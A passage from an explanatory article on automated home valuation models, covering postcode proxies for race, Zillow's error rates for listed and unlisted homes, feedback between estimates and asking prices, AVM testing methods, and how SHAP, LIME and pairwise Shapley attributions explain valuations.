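| Asking price | Perhaps a little, through bargaining | Depends how sellers choose it | Only for listed homes | Depends on the purpose |

Floor area is the only input with a clear row in the table. Photographs are difficult because a single picture can contain several inputs, such as a rotten window frame, a logo and a neighbour's car, and each would get different answers. Approving "photographs" therefore settles very little until someone finds out what the model uses in them.

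### When a postcode stands in for race

Location affects prices so strongly that an AVM without it would be nearly useless. But a postcode also reveals a lot about who lives nearby. Suppose identical houses sell for 300 in one district and 250 in another, and most residents of the cheaper district are Black. A model with no column for race will learn to subtract 50 for the cheaper postcode. Some of the 50 may reflect a longer commute, and some may reflect white buyers' reluctance to live there. With only these two districts in the data, the model can't separate the two causes, for the same reason it couldn't separate floor area from the watermark.

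So leaving race out of the data is not enough. Zhu, Neal and Young (2024), in *Racial Disparities in Automated Valuation Models*, warn that AVMs can show racial disparities even when the algorithm ignores the majority race of the neighbourhood and the race of the buyer. Their study includes data on each property's condition, which matters because AVMs often have little information about the inside of a house. Zillow says, for instance, that the Zestimate doesn't reflect unreported remodelling.

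Any model without condition data will make larger errors in a district where renovated and neglected houses stand side by side than in one where the houses are all in similar repair. An auditor who also lacks the condition data can't tell whether the larger errors come from the missing information or from the way the model treats the district. The owners get worse valuations in either case, but better inspection data would fix only the errors caused by the missing information.

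An audit also has to look at more than the size of the errors. Kennedy (2023), who heads the AVM-testing company AVMetrics, set out one approach in a letter to US regulators. The auditor compares valuations with open-market sale prices and looks separately for outlying valuations, statistical bias and variance.

Suppose four houses in one district have errors of +6, −6, +6 and −6%, and four in another have errors of −6% each. The median absolute error is 6% in both districts. In the first, the errors average zero, so the problem is variance. In the second, the model undervalues every house, so every owner who borrows against the estimate gets too small a loan. Kennedy thinks outlying valuations cause the most tangible harm and variance the least. That seems right for a single household whose estimate is 40% too low.

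Wealth complicates the comparison. According to *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market*, the Zestimate tends to be more accurate in rich neighbourhoods than in poor ones. Part of such a gap could arise because the same dollar error is a larger percentage of a lower price. If a model doesn't account for $20,000 of needed roof repairs, the error is 5% on a $400,000 house and 20% on a $100,000 house. Where majority-Black neighbourhoods have cheaper houses, some of the gap in percentage errors will come from price alone.

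All these comparisons treat the sale price as correct. If prejudice has lowered prices in a district, an AVM that reproduces those prices exactly will show no error there and pass the audit. The audit can only detect disparities that the model adds to those already in the prices. A lender may be satisfied with the lowered price because it could sell the house for that amount, but a homeowner has reason to see that price as carrying past discrimination into a new loan. More accurate estimates would not resolve this disagreement.

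### Zillow's two error rates

The asking price is a harder case than the watermark because it is a sensible thing to consult. The seller has lived in the house, and an agent has usually advised on the figure. Zillow publishes separate accuracy tables for homes that are on the market and homes that aren't. These are its national figures in the tables dated July 28, 2025:

| | Listed homes | Unlisted homes |
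|---|---|---|
| Median error | 1.83% | 7.01% |
| Within 5% of sale price | 83.95% | 38.69% |
| Within 10% | 95.39% | 62.71% |
| Within 20% | 98.83% | 83.20% |

On a house that sells for $400,000, Zillow's median error is about $7,300 (1.8%) if the house is listed and $28,000 (7%) if it isn't. About one unlisted home in six has an estimate that is off by more than 20%. In March 2022 the median errors were 1.9% and 6.9%, so the gap has hardly changed. Zillow says the gap exists because listing data provide valuable signals about the eventual sale price and aren't available for homes off the market.

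The figures for individual cities suggest that the asking price is an important part of those signals. The median error on unlisted homes is 11.37% in Pittsburgh and 6.74% in Boston, but on listed homes it is 2.39% and 2.45%. The gap between the cities almost disappears once homes are listed, as one would expect if the estimate then depended mainly on the asking price. San Francisco has the highest error on listed homes of any metropolitan area in the table, 3.08%, although four others have higher errors on unlisted homes. Buyers there are known for paying well over the asking price, which would make it a poor guide to the sale price. This evidence is only circumstantial, because a listing adds other information too.

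Zillow also says that once a home has been on the market for a year, it values the home using its method for unlisted homes. This can create a large difference between the asking price and the Zestimate, even though the house and its asking price may not have changed since the day before. Homes that go unsold for a year are probably overpriced, however, so the change might be smaller for a typical listed home.

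### How the estimate and the asking price influence each other

Fu, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Interactions*, followed about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh from March 2019 to March 2021. They copied each home's Zillow page roughly every two weeks, so they had the estimates that people saw at the time. They could not have got these from the "history" graph on Zillow's site, which shows what the current algorithm would have estimated in the past. About 44,000 of the homes went on the market during the study, and some 39,000 of those had records complete enough for the main analysis.

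Zillow's estimate jumped as soon as a home was listed for sale. In Pittsburgh, the average estimate was $224,000 just before listing and $249,000 just after, when the average asking price was $252,000. In Boston, it rose from $836,000 to $880,000, with an average asking price of $888,000. These averages somewhat overstate the jump, because Zillow is more likely to withdraw an estimate that is far from the asking price, and withdrawn estimates are missing from the after-listing average. Fu and colleagues also found that, with other features held constant, a 1% higher asking price went with a 0.717% higher new estimate, while a 1% higher old estimate went with a new estimate only 0.254% higher.

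Zillow and the seller could have responded separately to the same news about the market. To check this, Fu and colleagues compared pages copied the day before a listing with pages copied the day after. The estimate was only slightly more closely related to the asking price the day after (0.599, against 0.574 the day before, on the same scale). That is weak evidence on its own, but Zillow publicly describes the listing price as one of the Zestimate's inputs, so the direct influence is hardly in doubt.

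The Zestimate also influences the seller's asking price. This is harder to show, because a seller may ask more for a fine garden that the Zestimate also reflects, without having been affected by the estimate. The researchers needed something that changed the estimate but that the seller didn't know about. They used the estimates of similar homes in other neighbourhoods, choosing homes that Zillow's page had shown as comparisons in no more than two of six snapshots. A seller would hardly have noticed these homes, so they could affect the asking price only through the Zestimate. By this method, a 1% higher estimate before listing raised the asking price by 0.66%.

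The effect was 0.88% in Austin and 0.55% in Pittsburgh. Texas doesn't require sellers to disclose sale prices, so sellers in Austin have less information from other sources.

A revised version of the paper, *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?* (Fu, Jin and Liu, 2022), uses a different source of variation, Zillow's algorithm updates in April, June and October 2019. Each update abruptly changed most estimates while the houses stayed the same. The estimated effect on the asking price was 0.733% for homes listed in 2019, and 0.579% for only those listed within about a month of an update. Two quite different methods therefore show that sellers respond strongly, although the exact figure is uncertain.

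This weakens the asking price as evidence of value. Sellers know their houses, but they base their asking prices partly on the Zestimate, so the prices aren't fully independent opinions. When Zillow uses an asking price to update the Zestimate, it is partly reusing its own earlier estimate.

### Why copying doesn't explain the whole gap

Copying the asking price may not fully explain why Zillow's error falls below 7% once a home is listed, because the agent also updates the recorded facts about the home. The listing may correct the floor area or mention a new kitchen. Fu and colleagues suggest that some houses look worse in the data before listing because their owners have renovated them without Zillow's knowledge. These updated facts would make an AVM more accurate even if it never used the asking price.

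The asking price can also reflect facts that are not in any other column of the data. If a seller adds $30,000 for a view, and buyers agree that the view is worth that much, an estimate that rises with the asking price becomes more accurate for a fairly good reason.

The homes and the timing may also differ. Zillow's tables cover 1.9 million listed homes and 116.3 million unlisted ones, and standard houses that often change hands may be easier to value. The homes probably differ less than these totals suggest, because nobody can calculate an error until a home sells, and most homes that sell have been on the market. An estimate made before listing also has to predict further ahead. In Fu and colleagues' first sample, homes took an average of 69 to 94 days from listing to closing, depending on the city.

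Valuing the same homes on the same date with different information would separate these causes. Suppose the median error is 7% without any listing data, 4% with the agent's new facts but no asking price, and 2% with all the listing data. The new facts would then have removed three percentage points of error and the asking price another two. Zillow's published error rates don't separate the two effects, but the company could run this comparison because it already has a version of its model that values a listed home as if it weren't for sale.

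Some evidence suggests that the estimates follow asking prices too closely. In all three cities, estimates made before listing tended to be below the eventual sale price. After listing, they were above it in almost every period that Fu and colleagues examined. If the listing had only supplied missing facts, the estimates should have risen towards the sale price without passing it. Sellers often ask for more than they get, and the estimates seem to include some of that excess.

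### The missing evidence of runaway feedback

If sellers base their asking prices on the Zestimate and the Zestimate moves toward those prices, an error could in principle reinforce itself. It could also spread, because Zillow values a home partly by comparison with others, and listing one home can affect the estimates of as many as 150 properties. Sellers and buyers also gave more weight to estimates above their own expectations than to estimates below them, so upward errors might last longer. Fu and colleagues worried that this could contribute to a housing bubble, and they cite a theoretical model by Malik in which such a loop becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy.

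Their own tests found no such effect, mainly because each step passes on less than the whole error. Suppose an estimate is 1% too high and the seller raises the asking price by 0.733%. Even if the next estimate copied the asking price completely, it would be only 0.733% too high. The error would fall to 0.54% after another seller responded, and to about 0.2% after five rounds. In practice, Zillow averages many comparable homes, so high and low errors partly cancel out. Averaging wouldn't help if an update raised every estimate in a city at once, but the error would still shrink at each step. The revised paper's simulations gave the same result.

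The COVID-19 pandemic provided a test with real prices. Fu and colleagues studied homes that were already on the market when the US declared a national emergency on March 13, 2020, and found a buyer before May. They compared the ratio of sale price to asking price with the same neighbourhood's ratio in 2019. This showed where the first weeks of the pandemic had pushed prices up or down. If the loop amplified disturbances, the gaps between these neighbourhoods, in both prices and estimates, should have widened over the following months, but they didn't. The revised paper, which compared zip codes, found that the initial gaps faded within a few months.

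This test showed no spiral, which is reassuring, but it covers only one large shock in three cities, and Fu and colleagues point out that a later shock in the opposite direction could have hidden the effect. They also suspect that large disturbances make users doubt the Zestimate and lead Zillow to withdraw estimates, while small or gradual errors might do neither.

Even without a spiral, a widely read estimate slightly reduces the AVM's measured error, because it moves the sale price towards it and developers measure error against that price. In the revised paper, a 1% higher estimate after listing raised the sale price by 0.081% for a given asking price (the first version put it at 0.26%). This effect is too small to explain much of the gap between 1.83% and 7.01%.

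### Testing a model without the asking price

A test that hides every sale price can still reveal most of the answer through the asking price. Each quarter, AVMetrics sends AVM providers between 750,000 and 1.2 million properties without their sale prices, and the providers return estimates within 48 hours. The company checks that no model had access to the recent sale. These controls would stop a model from copying the sale price, but not from copying an asking price that is already public.

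Kennedy writes in his letter that AVMetrics has therefore introduced a method that keeps models from anchoring on the listing price, and that most providers now consider it fairer. One way to do this is to collect estimates for a very large number of homes while they are off the market, wait until some of them sell, and compare the estimates with the sale prices. Kennedy sells such tests, and almost all US developers of AVMs are his clients, so his report of wide agreement is not neutral, but the reasoning behind the method doesn't depend on that agreement.

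Another approach is to measure the jump directly. The Housing Center of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank in Washington, did this in 2024. As MBA Newslink's *AVMs Take Center Stage as New Rules Spotlight Performance* recounts, AEI graded five AVMs from different providers, whose names it kept confidential. It used the same 10,000 random properties for all of them, in 34 counties, with valuations from 2018 to 2023. One of its criteria was "springiness", meaning how much an estimate springs to the list or sale price. If an estimate is 300 before listing, the asking price is 360 and the new estimate is 345, then the estimate has moved 45 of the 60, or three quarters of the way. (This is a simple illustration, not necessarily AEI's formula.)

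AEI graded springiness separately from the ordinary instability of an estimate, which it called "bounciness" and measured by how often an estimate jumped by at least 10% and then moved back by at least 5%. It also graded providers on coverage, on how well they predicted later sale prices, and on usefulness for a house price index. The providers' scores differed most on springiness, and some received failing grades. This suggests that relying heavily on the list or sale price is a developer's choice, since some developers evidently rely on it less.

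HouseCanary, which sells AVMs, argues in *Why Prelist Benchmarks Matter More for AVM Accuracy* for testing models on homes before they are listed. It says that a model that relied only on the list price could score well on homes for sale while ignoring other market factors, and that such models often perform much worse on unlisted homes. Elsewhere HouseCanary proposes as minimum standards that at least 80% of estimates fall within 10% of the price in a purchase test, and at least 60% in a test before listing. If Zillow's figure for unlisted homes is comparable to a pre-listing test, the Zestimate passes both standards nationally, with 95.39% and 62.71%, but fails the second in Pittsburgh, with 45.67%. A company whose models do well in pre-listing tests has an interest in making those tests standard.

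Refinancing offers a third kind of test. Owners who replace their mortgage usually aren't selling, so there is no asking price to copy, but an appraiser often values the house for the new loan. Clear Capital's *A Lender’s Guide to the Top 3 AVM Testing Methods* describes this test as hard to game, because most AVM providers can't see the appraisals. It also works in places where sale prices are hard to find. The disadvantage, which Clear Capital acknowledges, is that the test compares the model's estimate with an appraiser's opinion instead of a price someone paid.

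### When more data is better

Zillow holds that more data makes an estimate more accurate. The asking price is available, nobody forbids its use, and it is one of the best predictors of what a listed home will sell for. If the aim is to predict that sale price, it is hard to see why the developer should ignore it. Leaving it out to make the test look better would give website visitors a worse forecast.

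A home-equity borrower, by contrast, stays in the house, so there is usually no listing. A lender that chose an AVM for its 1.83% error would be lending on estimates with an error near 7%. It would expect about one estimate in twenty to be off by more than 10%, when the true figure is more than one in three. The harm comes from testing the model on listed houses, which leads the lender to expect the same accuracy on unlisted ones. The asking price hasn't made the model worse at valuing those. Reporting the two error rates separately, as Zillow does, removes much of this problem for anyone who checks the figure for unlisted houses.

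Even when a home is listed, a copy of the asking price doesn't help someone who is deciding what to offer and wants to know whether that price is fair. If the estimate has mostly moved to the asking price, the match between them looks like a second opinion but is no evidence that the price is fair.

In the first version of their paper, Fu and colleagues compared homes whose new estimate was up to 0.1% above the asking price with homes whose estimate was up to 1% below it. For a home listed at $400,000, that means at most $400 above or $4,000 below. The homes with estimates just above the asking price found a buyer about 17% sooner, although they didn't sell for noticeably more. A difference of a few hundred dollars from the asking price is almost no evidence of a house's value, yet it apparently affected how quickly people bought.

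For a property tax, the asking price fails for another reason. Two identical houses on the same street would get different bills if one owner had tried to sell that year and named an ambitious price. Using the asking price might well bring the estimates closer to what each house would fetch, but a tax authority also has to treat the neighbours alike.

### Appraisers who know the contract price

Human appraisers face a similar temptation. When someone buys a house with a mortgage, the appraiser usually knows the contract price, which is an even better clue than the asking price. *AVM versus Appraisal-Based Underwriting in Refinance Mortgages* (Krivorotov and Lacour-Little, 2020) reports that extensive research has confirmed significant anchoring to the contract price. Appraisers set the value at or above it the vast majority of the time.

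Close agreement alone would prove little, since a price that a real buyer has accepted is good evidence of what the house is worth. It is more suspicious that so few valuations fall below the contract price. If appraisers ignored that price, their errors should fall on both sides of it, and a good share of valuations would come in below. A low valuation can stop a sale, because the lender may reduce the loan and the buyer may not have the cash to make up the difference. Everyone involved in the sale, except perhaps the lender, would therefore rather see the contract price confirmed. An AVM is under no such pressure, but its developer advertises an error rate, and using the asking price as an input lowers that rate.

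The effect on the lender is much the same in both cases. The lender pays for a valuation to find out whether the buyer has agreed to pay too much, and a figure that starts from the agreed price is a poor way to check that. Withholding the price would make the valuation more independent but probably less accurate on average, because the appraiser would lose a real source of information. A lender has reason to accept that loss if it wants a check on the price, but not if it only wants the best forecast of the sale price.

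Refinancing removes the contract price, but appraisers' bias is still hard to measure. Krivorotov and Lacour-Little explain that there is no sale to compare the appraisal with, so most researchers have used AVM estimates or updated earlier sale prices, both of which are noisy. The lack of a sale is also a problem for Clear Capital's test. A lender that checks AVMs against refinance appraisals avoids the asking price, but if the appraisals are too high, AVMs that are also too high will score better.

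## Dividing one valuation among its inputs

Someone who has ruled out the watermark as a reason for a price still has to find out whether a particular model uses it. For the Watermark model, reading the formula is enough. For a neural network, developers usually use attribution, which divides a single prediction into an amount for each feature. For example, attribution might show that a house's floor area added 80 to the estimate, its garage added 15 and its age subtracted 20.

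These amounts are measured from a starting point, usually the model's average prediction over a background sample, which is a set of houses chosen for comparison. In the toy market, half the houses sold for 300 and half for 500, so the average is 400. The Size, Watermark and Mixed models all price the large house with a watermark at 500. For each model, an attribution therefore has to divide the 100 above the average between floor area and watermark, and a useful attribution should divide it differently for each one.

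### Revealing one feature at a time

The best-known way to divide the amount comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for sharing a group's winnings among players who had contributed different amounts. When the rule is used to explain a prediction, it treats the features as the players and the prediction as the winnings. The calculation starts with every feature hidden and an estimate of 400. It then reveals the house's features one at a time and credits each with the change it makes to the estimate.

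The order can affect the result. Suppose a fourth model, called Both, returns 500 if a house has 200 square metres and a watermark, and 300 otherwise. It also fits every past sale. If the calculation reveals the area first, the house has an equal chance of having a watermark or not, so the estimate stays at 400 and the area gets nothing. The watermark then gets 100. In the opposite order, the area gets the 100. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders, so here each feature gets 50.

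The general formula for the credit of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that doesn't include i. |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the estimate when only those features are known. The second bracket is the change in the estimate when feature i joins the set. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features, that share is 1/3 when i comes first, 1/3 when it comes last, and, when it comes second, 1/6 for each of the two features that could come before it.

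With only area (A) and watermark (B), the formula for the area shrinks to:

φ_A = ½ [ v(A) − v(nothing) ] + ½ [ v(A and B) − v(B) ]

In *From Abstract to Actionable*, Xu, Chau and Burden (2025) list four properties that make this division attractive. The credits add up to the prediction minus the starting point. Two features that always contribute equally get equal credit. A feature that never changes v gets no credit. If a payout is the sum of several smaller payouts, a feature's credit is the sum of its credits in each. Shapley proved that no other rule has all four properties.

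In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee used this rule to build SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a general method for explaining models. An exact calculation needs an estimate for every possible set of known features, and a model with 25 features has about 34 million such sets. SHAP software therefore either estimates the result from a sample of the sets or, for models made of decision trees, uses the structure of the trees to calculate it faster.

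### What the model sees when a feature is hidden

The formula doesn't define v(S), and the answer can depend on which definition is chosen. An appraisal model needs a number in every column, so an explanation method that leaves out the floor area has to put something in its place.

Zero is a simple starting point, but it can be absurd. The Size model, 100 + 2A, values a house of zero square metres at 100. Relative to that house, the large house's area contributes 400 to its valuation.

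The marginal version of the Shapley value takes the missing values from the background sample, regardless of the known features. To find v(A) for the Mixed model, 200 + A + 100B, the method keeps the area at 200 and takes the watermark value from each background house in turn. Half of the houses have no watermark, which gives 400, and half have one, which gives 500, so the average is 450. Revealing the area first therefore adds 50 to the starting estimate of 400, and revealing the watermark then adds another 50. The amounts are the same in the opposite order, so each feature gets 50.

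In the Size model, revealing the watermark never changes the valuation, because the formula doesn't use it. The area therefore gets 100 and the watermark gets 0. The Watermark model gives the reverse.

The conditional version takes the missing values only from background houses that match what is already known. If the area is 200, only the large houses qualify, and all of those have a watermark. Every model prices them at 500. Revealing the area first raises the estimate from 400 to 500, and the watermark then adds nothing. Revealing the watermark first gives it the whole 100, because every house with a watermark is large. Averaging the two orders gives each feature 50 in all three models.

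| Model | Marginal: area | Marginal: watermark | Conditional: area | Conditional: watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Watermark | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Mixed | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

So the conditional version gives half the credit to floor area in a model that ignores floor area. Xu and colleagues note that correlation between features can give credit to a feature with no influence on the output. This doesn't violate the rule that a feature which never changes v gets nothing, because floor area does change v. Someone who learns that a house is large can infer that it has a watermark, and so can better guess the model's price.

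The three models get identical conditional attributions because the method uses only their prices for kinds of houses that occur in the background sample, and the models agree on all of those. Any other model that agreed with them on those houses, including Both, would get the same attributions. If a good feature and a spurious one are perfectly correlated in the data, the conditional version cannot detect the shortcut, however much computation it uses.

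A few exceptions in the data don't help much. The earlier set of 100 test houses can serve as the background sample, with 50 small houses, 45 large ones with a watermark and five large ones without. The Watermark model's average price for these houses is 390, and its price for a large house with a watermark is 110 higher, so an attribution for that house has to divide 110 between the two inputs. The conditional version gives 65 to the watermark and 45 to the area. The Size model's average price is 400, and the conditional version still gives 50 to each input, because every house with a watermark is large. An auditor would therefore see the watermark get 65 in a model that uses only the watermark and 50 in a model that doesn't use it. The marginal version gives the watermark 110 in the Watermark model and 0 in the Size model.

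### True to the model or true to the data

Both versions have defenders. Dominik Janzing and two colleagues argued for the marginal version in 2020, reasoning that explaining a model is a question about causes. The inputs cause the output, so to learn what an input does, one has to set its value instead of observing which values go with it. The conditional version uses only observed associations. In the Watermark model, it credits floor area because large houses tend to have watermarks, which is a fact about the estate agency and not about the model.

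The objection to the marginal version is that it relies on prices for houses that don't exist. In the toy market, it combines 200 square metres with no watermark, which never occurred among the past sales. With real data, it might put a thirtieth-floor flat in a five-storey building or eight bedrooms in a studio. The training data doesn't determine what a flexible model should return for these combinations, so its valuations could be almost arbitrary, and they are still included in the average. Xu and colleagues warn that these unrealistic cases can produce misleading attributions.

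In the toy market, however, those unfamiliar houses are the only ones on which Size, Watermark and Mixed disagree, so a method that avoids them misses the evidence that would distinguish the three. It helps to check which unfamiliar houses a method has used, because a large house without a logo on its photographs will probably turn up eventually, but an eight-bedroom studio cannot exist.

Hugh Chen and colleagues concluded in the 2020 paper *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice depends on what the explanation is for. Someone refused a loan wants to know what the model did with their application, which calls for the marginal version. A biologist who fits a model to learn which genes are associated with a disease wants to understand the pattern in nature rather than the model. An economist studying what distinguishes expensive houses is in the biologist's position.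 A lender who wants to know whether an AVM relies on a logo is asking about the model and should use the marginal version.

The conditional version is also useful in an audit because it can reveal an input that stands in for something the model doesn't read. In the earlier example of two districts, the model has no column for race but uses the postcode to price identical houses at 300 in one district and 250 in the mostly Black one. Suppose an auditor adds a column recording the majority race of each district, which the model never reads, and explains the price of a house in the cheaper district. If the districts have equally many houses, the average price is 275, and this house is priced 25 below it. The marginal version assigns the whole difference to the postcode and none to race. The conditional version assigns 12.5 to each, which shows that the model's prices follow race even though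 race isn't an input. A zero attribution from the marginal version shows only that the model doesn't read that column.

### The same house with two different explanations

The choice of how to fill in hidden features can make a large difference on real houses. Xu and colleagues trained a model on sales in King County, Washington, from January 2020 to October 2023, and tested it on sales from December 2023. Its median error was 10.6%. They then explained its predictions using seven ways of filling in hidden features. For one home of 1,360 square feet (126 square metres), the floor area lowered the predicted price by $97,000 under the marginal version and by $316,000 under the conditional version.

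Both figures are calculated correctly. The conditional one probably includes the effects of other features that tend to go with a small floor area, such as fewer bathrooms or a cheaper neighbourhood. So an owner who took it to mean that an extension would raise the model's valuation by $316,000 would be badly misled.

To compare the methods without depending on one home, Xu and colleagues took random pairs of homes and divided the difference in the credit for floor area by the difference in floor area. This gives an average price per square foot:

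| What replaces a hidden feature | Average credit per square foot |
|---|---|
| Zero | $95 |
| Values from all training homes, regardless of the known features (marginal) | $172 |
| Values from training homes given the known features (conditional) | $234 |
| Values from a condensed summary of the training homes (marginal) | $260 |

The difference between the two marginal figures is perhaps the most worrying, because both come from the same idea. Replacing the full set of training homes with a summary raised the credit for a square foot by half. Across the test homes, it also changed which feature looked most important, from the official grade for construction quality to floor area. A report that says only "we used SHAP" leaves out information that a reader needs.

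The choice of background houses matters just as much. Suppose a lender explains the Watermark model's price of 500 using only the agency's own listings as background. They all have the watermark, and the model prices them all at 500. The starting point is then also 500, which leaves nothing to divide, so the watermark gets zero. The attribution is correct, since the watermark doesn't distinguish this house from the agency's others, but a reader could easily conclude that the model ignores watermarks.

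For a similar reason, the credit a feature gets can differ from the amount by which the price would fall without it. In the Mixed model, the watermark on the large house gets 50 with the marginal version, but removing it lowers the price by 100. The credit is smaller because the attribution compares the house with a background in which half the houses already have a watermark. In the Both model, the watermark also gets 50, but removing it lowers the price by 200. Two models can therefore have the same attributions for a house even though editing the photograph changes their predicted prices by very different amounts.

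### Fitting a straight line near one house

Marco Ribeiro and two colleagues published an older method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), in 2016. It is based on the idea that even a very complicated model may behave almost like a simple formula for houses similar to the one being explained. LIME doesn't divide the price among the inputs.

LIME makes many altered copies of the house, with a little more floor area or a different number of bedrooms, and asks the model to price each one. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original. Then it fits a simple linear formula to the model's prices by choosing the coefficients that make this total small:

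Σ w(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]²

Here z is an altered copy, w(z) is its weight, f(z) is the model's price for it and g(z) is the price from the simple formula. The fit works like a hedonic regression, except that the prices come from the model instead of from buyers. The explanation consists of the coefficients of g.

Suppose a model values a house of 200 square metres at 500, and values copies of 150 and 250 square metres at 400 and 540, so extra space adds less as the house gets larger. If the original has a weight of 1 and each copy a weight of ½, the best straight line rises by 1.4 per square metre and passes through 485 at 200 square metres. The explanation therefore falls 15 short of the model's valuation. LIME doesn't force the line through that valuation, because it fits the line to all the copies together. Users often limit LIME to a few features to keep the explanation short, and this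 can widen the gap.

SHAP's credits do add up, because the method requires it. KernelSHAP, a common way of estimating them, also uses a weighted linear fit, but its copies differ in which features are known, and Lundberg and Lee chose the weights so that the coefficients are Shapley values. The conditional attributions for the toy models also add up exactly. Adding up makes an explanation easier to present to a homeowner, but it doesn't make the explanation a more accurate account of the model.

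The two methods also measure different things. For the Size model, LIME would give 2 per square metre, the amount the next square metre would add, which is the figure an owner needs when planning an extension. SHAP would show that the area as a whole puts the house 100 above the average, which is more useful to an owner who wonders why the house is worth more than most.

If LIME changes the area and the watermark independently, it can tell the toy models apart. It finds area and watermark coefficients of 2 and 0 for Size, 0 and 200 for Watermark, and 1 and 100 for Mixed. Like the marginal version, it can do this because some of its copies are large houses without a watermark, and it has the same weakness when the copies become unrealistic. The user also has to choose the size of the neighbourhood, because the copies hardly differ in a narrow one and a straight line may fit badly in a wide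 one.

### Comparing a house with one other house

Appraisers usually start with a similar house that sold recently, rather than an average, and adjust its price for differences such as an extra bathroom or a busier road. Pairwise Shapley values, which Xu and colleagues developed at Zillow, follow this practice by replacing the whole background sample with one comparable house. When the method hides a feature, it gives the model the comparable's value instead. The credits then add up to the difference between the model's prices for the two houses.

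One of their examples explains the model's price for a King County home that is 430 square feet smaller than its comparable. The size difference lowers the price by $27,000, and a traffic noise level two units lower raises it by $38,000. An owner can check both comparisons against a specific, real house. Ordinary SHAP starts from an average over many homes, so nobody can say which floor area the $97,000 reduction was measured from.

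The method is also fast. Explaining one home took 0.08 seconds, compared with 1.83 for the marginal version and 1.71 for the conditional one.

Xu and colleagues tried choosing the comparable at random, by a general numerical measure of similarity, and by criteria like those appraisers use. The three methods gave averages of $189 to $191 per square foot. They report no significant differences among the three, but their table gives p-values of 0.0004 and 0.0002 for the random pairs against the other two, which most statisticians would call significant. The averages are so close that this may not matter much.

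One test of the pairwise method is weaker evidence than it looks. Xu and colleagues changed only the floor area of 500 homes, by up to 250 square feet in either direction, and checked whether the credit for floor area changed by as much as the predicted price. With the conditional version, much of the change went to other features. With the pairwise method, the two changes matched exactly, but this was guaranteed because the method's definition gives a feature the whole difference in predicted price when two houses differ only in that feature.

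Another test measured how often the credits had the expected sign, with more space or a better grade raising the price and more traffic noise lowering it. The pairwise method did best on all three. This test is useful for finding a model that has learned something odd, if the method is already known to be faithful. It is poor evidence that the method is faithful, because a method that always returned what appraisers expect would get a perfect score whatever the model did.

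On the toy models, the attributions depend on the comparable. All three models price the large house 200 higher than a small house without a watermark, which they price at 300. The pairwise method attributes all 200 to the area for the Size model, all 200 to the watermark for the Watermark model, and 100 to each for the Mixed model. If the comparable is instead another large house from the same agency, every feature gets zero, because the two houses have the same feature values and the same price.

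Features that match those of the comparables drop out of the explanation. Xu and colleagues count this as an advantage because it makes the explanation shorter and lets an analyst hold the neighbourhood constant. But it can also hide a shortcut the model is using. If the agency takes only large houses, the closest comparables for a large house will tend to be the agency's too, with the same watermark. Choosing closer comparables, which is normally good practice, therefore makes the watermark more likely to drop out of the explanation.

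An auditor should therefore choose a comparable that matches the house in everything except the suspicious feature. When the large house is compared with a 200-square-metre house without a watermark, the credit for its watermark is 0 in Size, 100 in Mixed and 200 in Watermark. However, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that unusual homes may have no suitable comparable, and that the problem gets worse as the number of features grows.

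They also caution that their method, like other attribution methods, captures correlations and not causes. However, the pairwise and marginal versions do change the model's inputs and record how its output changes, so they provide evidence about what causes the model's price, though not about what causes buyers to pay more. The credit for a watermark can therefore still look just like the credit for a garage. Some variants of the Shapley value, such as Causal Shapley Values, account for which features affect which others, but the analyst has to supply that knowledge, which often nobody has.

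### What SHAP found in Gangnam

SHAP has become the usual choice in research on property models. *Literature Review of Explainable Machine Learning in Real Estate*, by Staško and Grundspeņķis, found 17 relevant articles, which most often combined SHAP with XGBoost, a method that builds a prediction from many decision trees. The review lists causal dependencies as a gap in this research. *Interpretable Machine Learning for the German residential rental market* (Bachmann, 2025) applied SHAP to three kinds of model with more than 2.4 million observations. Tax assessors are also interested. An IAAO session scheduled for October 15, 2026, *Enhancing Property Valuation with Explainable AI and AI-Driven Comparable Ranking*, covers combining SHAP with software that ranks comparable houses.

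Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Explainable AI-Based Mass Appraisal*, studied 15,162 sales of flats in Gangnam, an expensive district of Seoul, from 2006 to 2017. They fitted a linear regression and a random forest, which averages the predictions of several decision trees. The forest had a mean error of 5.9%, compared with 12.2% for the regression. They then ranked 25 features by the average size of their SHAP credits, ignoring whether each credit was positive or negative.

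| Feature | Rank in linear regression | Rank in random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 1 | 1 |
| Number of flats in the complex | 2 | 6 |
| Administrative neighbourhood | 3 | 4 |
| Construction year | 4 | 13 |
| National GDP | 5 | 3 |
| Date of sale | 7 | 16 |
| Number of buildings in the complex | 9 | 2 |

Floor area ranked first in both models. In the forest, it moved the estimate by about 221 million won on average, compared with an average sale price of 841 million. Permutation importance, which measures how much accuracy a model loses when one column is shuffled, also ranked floor area first in both models. This is somewhat reassuring, because a model that ignored floor area and priced flats by a logo would be unlikely to produce this result unless the method gave credit to features that were only correlated with the ones the model used.

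It is hard to tell whether it did, because Kim and colleagues don't report how they filled in hidden features. For the forest, they used TreeSHAP, a fast method for decision trees. It can fill in hidden features from a background sample, as the marginal version does, or from the number of training sales that went down each branch of a tree, which is closer to the conditional version.

The number of buildings and the number of flats both describe the size of a complex, but the two models ranked them very differently. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the forest's ability to find nonlinear relations and interactions. Overlap between the features may be another reason. They checked for overlap with the variance inflation factor, which measures how well the other features predict a given one, and were satisfied because most values were below 10. The value for the number of buildings was 7.3,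 which means that the other features in the check account for about 86% of its variation. Two models could therefore get nearly the same information from different columns, as with Size and Watermark.

The study also shows why an input's high rank doesn't explain a flat's price. In the forest, GDP ranked third and the date of sale sixteenth. Every flat sold in the same year has the same GDP figure, so GDP can't explain why one of them cost more than another. The forest may be using it largely to tell early sales from late ones. This works between 2006 and 2017, but a decision tree can't extend a trend beyond its data. If GDP were higher in a later year, the forest would return the same price as if GDP had stayed at the highest level in its data.

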